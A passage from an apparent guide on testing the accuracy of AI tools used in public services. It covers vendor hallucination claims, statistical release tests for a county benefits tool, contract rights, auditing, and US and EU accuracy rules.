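Sample size is a separate problem. By the zero-error rule, supporting a claim of fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding none. Pieces had written 5.4 million by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare, but comparing 300,000 of them with patients' records would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Counting clinicians' corrections takes much less work, and in the 2023 announcement a hospital's chief medical officer cited the low percentage of edits as a good sign. But clinicians can correct only the mistakes they notice, so the percentage could be low because the summaries are accurate or because clinicians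 read them in a hurry.

According to the announcement, Pieces also customised the output for each customer and relied partly on human supervision to keep hallucinations down. A hospital with a different setup or less supervision could therefore have had a different hallucination rate.

Smarter Technologies, another Dallas company, has since bought Pieces. It combined Pieces' note-taking technology with its own clinical AI in a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. Neither the old figure nor the attorney general's finding applies to that product, so a hospital considering it would need new measurements.

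### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

In 2023, the legal publisher LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations, its competitor Thomson Reuters said its method avoided hallucinations, and Casetext, another seller of legal AI, said it eliminated them. The method was retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant documents and the model then writes an answer from them.

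In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford University study, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested these promises. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable measure after seeing the results. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated less often than GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, so looking up documents probably helped. But they still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

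LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations, which a lawyer could misread as a promise about the whole answer. A tool can cite only real cases and still misstate what a court decided in one of them.

These rates are out of date, because vendors have had more than two years to change their products and the underlying models have improved greatly. The 2026 test on Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues can't replace them, because it had general-purpose models choose answers from a list, while these products write answers with citations. A buyer today needs a new test of the product on offer, and can run one without the vendor's help. The Stanford researchers had no access to the products' internal workings and tested them by asking questions and checking the answers.

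### When a local test contradicts the vendor

If the vendor's 1% applied to the invented county, a random sample of 400 cases would contain four wrong recommendations on average. The chance of 12 or more is

1 − Σ C(400, *j*) × 0.01^*j* × 0.99^(400 − *j*), summed from *j* = 0 to 11,

which is about 0.0009, or roughly one test in 1,000. The county can therefore reject the 1% figure for its own caseload, although its sample is 75 times smaller than the vendor's.

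Six errors would not have been enough to reject the vendor's claim. Even if the claim were true, about 21% of tests would produce six or more errors, and about 2% would produce nine or more. The county should decide before the test how many errors would make it reject the claim, as with the limits for its own release test.

The county also has to rule out its own mistakes. If the tool really is wrong in 1% of cases, the reference answers are wrong in 2%, and the errors are independent, the two disagree in about 3% of cases. That is 12 in 400, so careless marking alone could produce the county's result. Staff should re-examine all 12 cases and let the vendor challenge them. Once the vendor has seen these cases, the county can't use them to test a corrected version.

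If the errors are real, the vendor's figure may still be right for its other clients. The next step is to find out how the county's cases differ, for example by comparing error rates on photographs and digital payslips. If photographs cause most of the errors, the county could ask applicants for digital payslips where they have them, or send all photographs to a caseworker.

A small test can also refute an extremely low advertised error rate, even though it could never confirm one. If severe hallucinations occurred in 1 summary per 100,000, as advertised, a hospital that checked 400 random summaries would have only a 0.4% chance of finding one, so a single confirmed case would be strong evidence against that rate. Finding none would be little evidence for it, because even at a true rate of 0.1%, about two-thirds of such samples would contain no severe hallucination.

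### What small agencies can share

An office with three caseworkers may not have 200 hours for marking. It could mark 100 cases in 50 hours instead. If the vendor claims an error rate of 1% and the claim is true, four or more errors would occur in only about 2% of such tests, so finding that many would be strong evidence against the claim. This smaller test has a 99% chance of catching a tool that is wrong in 10% of the office's cases, but only a 35% chance of catching one that is wrong in 3%.

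Offices that apply the same rule can pool their cases. If ten counties each mark 40 random cases, each spends 20 hours and together they have a test set of 400. But the pooled result may not hold for every county. If one county finds five errors in its 40 cases, its own error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 27%. That county should mark more of its own cases before it relies on the group's average.

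Pooling also means sharing documents that contain people's wages and Social Security numbers. In March 2026, CAISI and the non-profit OpenMined began work on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential. Executive Gov reports that the methods should allow rigorous evaluation even when data protection rules prevent the parties from sharing data, models or benchmarks. Until ordinary offices can use these methods, counties could keep their own payslips, run the same test separately and share only the counts.

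Public benchmarks such as Public Benefits Bench cost an office almost nothing to consult. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that agencies increasingly use automated benchmarks to choose AI products when they have little time or money. NIST advises in its draft guidance that benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time, and less well when people are part of the process. A benchmark is therefore well suited to testing whether a tool copies gross pay correctly from a payslip, but less suited to testing how it applies a rule that changes every year or how caseworkers respond to its wrong recommendations.

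A vendor can also tune its tool to a public benchmark, or the questions can end up in a model's training data. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, avoids both problems by keeping the test data secret. An organisation submits a task and a dataset that others cannot access. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The organisation learns how leading models perform on its own data. In principle, a state could submit payslips on behalf of all its counties.

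Few agencies can use the programme yet. AITE started with three tests and results from one model, according to NIST's road map (2026). The first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*). The programme will accept very few further tests in its first phase, and in the early phases NIST will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually.

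Even a mature version of AITE would measure only part of what the county needs. NIST tests models that developers volunteer, so the scores would not cover the county's text extraction, coded checks or caseworkers. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results to carry over to new data and tasks. They also say that NIST does not endorse any product, so a vendor should not present a good AITE score as government approval.

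Federal agencies may get more direct help. The tasks listed in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) include guidelines and resources for agencies' own evaluations of AI systems. CAISI is also working on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. A small county could use those methods, but it would still have to run at least a short test on its own cases.

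### Evidence and contract rights to demand

Before buying, the county should ask the vendor for enough detail to judge whether the advertised rate applies to its own work:

- the number of cases checked and the number of errors, with separate counts for wrongful denials and wrongful grants
- how the vendor selected the cases, and the error rate for each type of document
- the definition of an error, including how the vendor treated omissions, unreadable files and cases the tool declined
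- the date of the test and the exact model, prompt and settings
- which steps of the pipeline the test covered, and whether people corrected the output first
- the results of every test of that version, including the ones the vendor did not advertise

A vendor may have to withhold other clients' documents, but it can still supply these counts and descriptions. If it doesn't, the county has no basis for using the advertised rate.

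The county also needs the right to run its own test and act on the result. It could start with a federal contract clause that GSA issued in September 2026 and that took effect on 19 October. The clause covers GSA purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations and plans formal rulemaking, so the wording may change. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

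Under the policy described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government can run automated assessments of the model for truthfulness, bias, safety and any other factor it chooses, and it can suspend use at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. The accuracy requirement is weaker. The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and must ensure that it acknowledges uncertainty, but does not have to meet any particular error rate.

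According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the clause also pairs notice of model changes with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure, but cautions that they lack GSA's bargaining power. A single county lacks it too, though several counties buying together would have more.

| Subject | Federal clause | What the county could add |
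|---|---|---|
| Testing | Government may run automated assessments of the model | A test of the whole pipeline on the county's own cases before it accepts the tool, with permission to publish the results |
| Changes | Notice within seven days of a material change that makes performance materially worse | Notice 30 days before any change to the model, prompt or settings, with access to both versions |
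| Suspension | Government may stop using the model at any time | No fees while the tool is suspended |
| Records | A summary of the steps that the system records | The input, output and version number for every case |
| Data | No training on government data unless the contract allows it | The same rule, with the locked test cases named explicitly |

The county's additions about changes to the tool matter most. If notice came seven days after a change that doubled the error rate from 3% to 6%, the tool would already have handled about 2,300 cases and made about 70 extra errors. The federal wording also depends on the contractor knowing that performance has got worse. A vendor could release an update that improves average accuracy across its 50 clients but makes the tool worse at reading photographed payslips, without knowing that the county's error rate had risen. With advance notice of every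 change, the county can run its own test cases on the new version before it goes into use.

The vendor may not hear about every change either. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that contractors remain responsible under the federal clause even when another company controls the model, but may depend on that company for news of changes. The county should therefore ask to see what notice the model's maker has promised the vendor. If the maker can change the model without telling anyone, the vendor can't keep a promise of 30 days' notice, and the county will have to rerun a set of test cases regularly to detect changes itself.

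## Deciding on release and auditing afterwards

A county with the right to test a tool and to stop using it still needs rules for when to release it and when to stop. A release procedure can have five steps:

1. Write down the limits, the number of test cases and the statistical rule. The official responsible for the benefit signs them before anyone runs the test.
2. Freeze the pipeline. Record the version of the model, prompt, schema, coded checks, checker model and referral threshold, along with the instructions for reviewers.
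3. Run the frozen pipeline on the locked test cases and compare the upper confidence bound for each kind of error with its limit.
4. Run the tool beside live work without using its output.
5. Put the tool into use in stages, each with a rule for stopping.

### Passing or failing the test

Suppose the invented county allows at most 5% of recommendations to be wrong. The 12 errors in 400 cases give an estimated error rate of 3.0%, but the two-sided 95% interval extends to 5.2%. The tool therefore fails if the county requires the whole interval to lie below the limit. It would pass if the county used the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is 4.8%.

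The choice depends on how much risk the county will accept of releasing a tool whose true error rate is 5%. The stricter rule limits that risk to 2.5%, while the one-sided bound allows a risk of 5%. Either is defensible, but an office that chooses after seeing the 12 errors can get whichever result it wants. If the county wrote down the stricter rule beforehand, the tool fails with 12 errors but would have passed with 11.

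That failure is weak evidence against the tool. With only 400 cases, a tool with a true error rate of 3% fails more often than it passes:

| Test cases | Most errors allowed | Chance that a tool with a 3% error rate passes | Marking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 11 | 46% | 200 hours |
| 800 | 27 | 77% | 400 hours |
| 1,600 | 62 | 98% | 800 hours |

If the county had marked 800 cases and found 24 errors, the estimate would still be 3.0%, but the interval would run from 1.9% to 4.4% and the tool would pass. The county can't pass the tool by adding 400 cases to the failed test and treating the total as if it had planned 800 from the start, but it can run a new test on 800 new cases. If each test has a 2.5% risk of approving a tool whose error rate is at the limit, the combined risk over two tests is about 5%.

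Marking more cases won't show that the tool alone meets the county's limit of 50 wrongful denials a month, because the first sample already shows that it exceeds the limit. The county has to change the pipeline, for example by adding the checker that reads the photograph, and then test the new version. Staff can test it against this limit by marking only denials. The limit would be 2.6% of about 1,900 denials a month. If staff drew 139 denials at random and found no errors, the upper end of the interval would be just below 2.6%. A random sample of all cases would need about 730 cases to include 139 denials.

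### A month beside live work

Next, caseworkers decide every case as they do now, while the tool processes the same uploads without showing them its results. This exposes the tool to conditions that a test set may lack, such as outages, duplicate uploads or a new payslip format. Its mistakes harm no applicants because nobody acts on them.

A parallel run also makes it possible to compare the tool with staff for little extra work. Suppose caseworkers get 2% of cases wrong and their errors are independent of the tool's. They would disagree with the tool on 488 of the month's 10,000 cases. Re-examining those would take about 122 hours at 15 minutes each, and would reveal 294 errors by the tool and 194 by caseworkers. It would miss the six cases that both got wrong. The real number of shared errors is probably higher, since a smudged digit can mislead both staff and the tool, so staff should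 also re-examine a random sample of the cases where they agreed with the tool.

However, caseworkers don't see the recommendations during a parallel run, so the county needs the trial with planted errors to learn how they respond to them.

### Staged release and the Utah pilot

A pilot in Utah shows how an agency can loosen oversight step by step. In October 2026, the state let an AI system from the company Nolla Health begin issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

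If physicians find no errors in 100 patients, the zero-error rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. The system could therefore still be making a wrong decision for one patient in 34 when advance approval ends. After 500 patients without an error, the bound is 0.6%, or about one in 170. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

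Those bounds assume that physicians notice every error and that later patients resemble the early ones. If physicians notice only 70% of errors, the bound after 500 patients with no recorded errors is about 0.85%. These risks may be acceptable for a system limited to a short list of acne creams, because that restriction limits the harm a wrong choice can do. The same numbers would be poor support for a system that prescribed blood thinners.

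The county could limit the harm in a similar way by using the tool at first only for recommended grants and leaving the other cases to staff, who would decide them without seeing the recommendation. The VA's survivor claims system has the same restriction.

Patient counts like Utah's would be too small for the county, which handles 500 cases in a working day. Reaching a set count also doesn't justify moving to the next stage unless the results are good enough. Suppose one team starts with 1,000 cases of both kinds, and a caseworker decides each one before seeing the tool's recommendation. The county could pause the release if the tool gets 45 or more wrong. A tool with a 3% error rate would reach that number less than 1% of the time, and a tool with a 5% error rate nearly 80% of the time.

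Methods for detecting errors should be ready before the first stage of release. The Home Office instead launched its asylum summaries while it was still working out how staff would report faulty ones.

### Auditing cases that nobody flagged

After release, the easiest errors to count are those somebody has already noticed, which can be a small part of the total. An audit of flagged cases would never find the 120 errors a month that pass both of the county's models. The county therefore needs a random sample of unflagged cases, and the auditors should work out each answer before they see the tool's.

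Appeals and complaints are a poor substitute for auditing. Suppose the tool's 150 wrongful denials and 150 wrongful grants all take effect, and one in five of the people wrongly denied files an appeal. The office would receive 30 justified appeals for 300 errors, none of them about a wrongful grant. The number of appeals can also fall without any drop in errors, for example if the decision letter no longer explains how to appeal. Appeals can still reveal new kinds of error. If five come from employees of the same company, the tool may be misreading that company's payslip format.

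Even a random audit is slow to detect a change. Suppose auditors check 200 unflagged cases a month, and the county investigates if they find six or more errors. At the current error rate, they would find two or three errors in a typical month, and six or more in about 4% of months by chance. If the error rate doubled, the audit would trigger an investigation in only 38% of months, while about 120 extra errors a month reached applicants. Combining three months of results and investigating at 13 or more errors raises the chance of detection to 73%, with about the same risk of a false alarm.

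An audit also has to cover everything the applicant receives, including the letter, and check whether the letter meets the law. The VA's checklist for automated survivor claims left out this legal check.

Other organisations have similar difficulties. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers. One is that correct answers for live cases often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. User feedback is not an adequate substitute. One workshop participant said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. According to a paper in the review, people may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or they don't know that they can.

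Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners find hard but did not measure how often monitoring fails, so their publication doesn't show which method works best. Monitoring is also easier for the county than for many organisations, because it keeps the payslip and two caseworkers can settle the right answer in half an hour. It is harder for an office that uses a chatbot for open-ended questions, where an expert may have to research each answer and the person who asked may never return.

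### Retesting after a change

The workshops reached no agreement on how often to retest a system. A fixed schedule is useful for catching gradual changes, but some events should trigger a test straight away:

| Change | What can go wrong | What the county should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model or settings | New errors in cases that the old version got right | Run old and new versions on the same cases before switching |
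| Prompt | A correction for one kind of case harms another | The same, including cases the correction was not meant to affect |
| Upload form or payslip format | Documents that the test set does not represent | Mark a sample of the new documents |
| Law or policy | Reference answers that are no longer correct | Update the rule and the reference answers, and add cases near the new boundary |

If the income limit rose from $2,500 to $2,600, for example, the reference answer for someone earning $2,550 would change from "ineligible" to "eligible". A tool that still applied the old limit would appear accurate on test cases with outdated answers.

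Running two versions on the same cases can reveal a difference that separate error rates would hide. Suppose an update raises the number of errors in 400 cases from 12 to 20. The confidence intervals for the two error rates, 1.6% to 5.2% and 3.1% to 7.6%, overlap widely. But if the update corrected two of the old errors and introduced ten new ones, there is good reason to delay it. An update equally likely to help or harm each of those 12 cases would harm ten or more only 1.9% of the time.

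Participants in the NIST workshops also said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. Vendors make some changes without announcing them. To detect these, the county could run the same 100 old cases through the tool every week and compare the output with the previous week's, which requires no new marking. Release decisions still need cases that the engineers have not seen, and the monthly audit supplies them.

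### What US federal rules require

The main US rules are in Memorandum M-25-21, which OMB, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. They bind only federal agencies, so the county could use them as a model but doesn't have to follow them. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their access to important government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding claims for critical federal benefits or whether people remain eligible for them.

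For high-impact uses, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results
- complete an impact assessment, have someone who did not help develop the AI review it, and have a named person sign to accept the risk
- monitor the AI for changes after release, and plan for reassessment after any significant modification
- train its operators and provide suitable human oversight
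- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate

An agency must test a system even if the vendor keeps its model secret, either by querying the system and observing the answers or by giving test data to the vendor and obtaining the results. OMB separately encourages agencies to make sure that vendors don't train on test data, which is easier if the agency runs the test itself.

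The memo sets no maximum error rate, so an agency could test thoroughly, record a rate of 20% and accept the risk. It also exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Systems that follow only human-written rules fall outside the memo's definition of AI, so the coded rules in the VA's survivor claims system would not count as AI by themselves.

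It is harder to decide when AI output counts as a "principal basis". In August 2026, the federal personnel office took the view that output generally does not count if an official independently reviews it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That is reasonable if the official reaches an independent decision. But under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact even with human oversight, and a caseworker who approves a recommendation without opening the payslip has not made an independent judgement. An agency that relies on this exception should measure how often its reviewers catch errors.

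Later policies build on the memo without replacing it. Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires contracts for buying language models to include terms on factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The Department of Homeland Security's revised policy uses M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI. It bars staff from denying benefits based solely on AI output, but the department's chief AI officer can now waive that ban where the law and government-wide policy allow, as MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports.

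### Missing records at the US tax agency

Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt M-25-21's minimum practices or safely stop using the AI. In September 2026, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported on five high-impact AI uses that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its workload. Four of the five had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

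The missing records concerned tests of data quality, a narrower matter than the accuracy of the AI's output. IRS staff said that they had checked the data and found it suitable, so the data may have been tested without a record being kept. But without records, an auditor can't tell what staff checked, and a later team can't repeat the test after an update. Five uses are also too few to represent the 225 in the agency's inventory.

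ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment and that the assessments for the other three followed older guidance. The IRS said it had introduced standard data checks in July and would complete the assessments by November, seven months after the deadline. A usable record for the county would include the signed limits, the frozen versions, the test cases and answers, every result and the name of the person who approved release.

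### Accuracy duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act includes a legal duty of accuracy, but that duty does not yet apply to tools like the county's. The Act treats some uses of AI that control access to essential public services as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits.

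Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The Act sets no percentage for these systems. A declared figure would help buyers compare products, but like any vendor's figure, it may not hold if the buyer's documents differ from those used in the vendor's tests.

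These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect six days earlier, moved the start for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay gives a standards committee time to finish detailed standards, but the dates will not move if the standards are late.

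Since 2 August 2026, an organisation that runs a chatbot under its own name has had to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

A high-risk system already in use before the new duties start for its category generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. However, the original Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changed.
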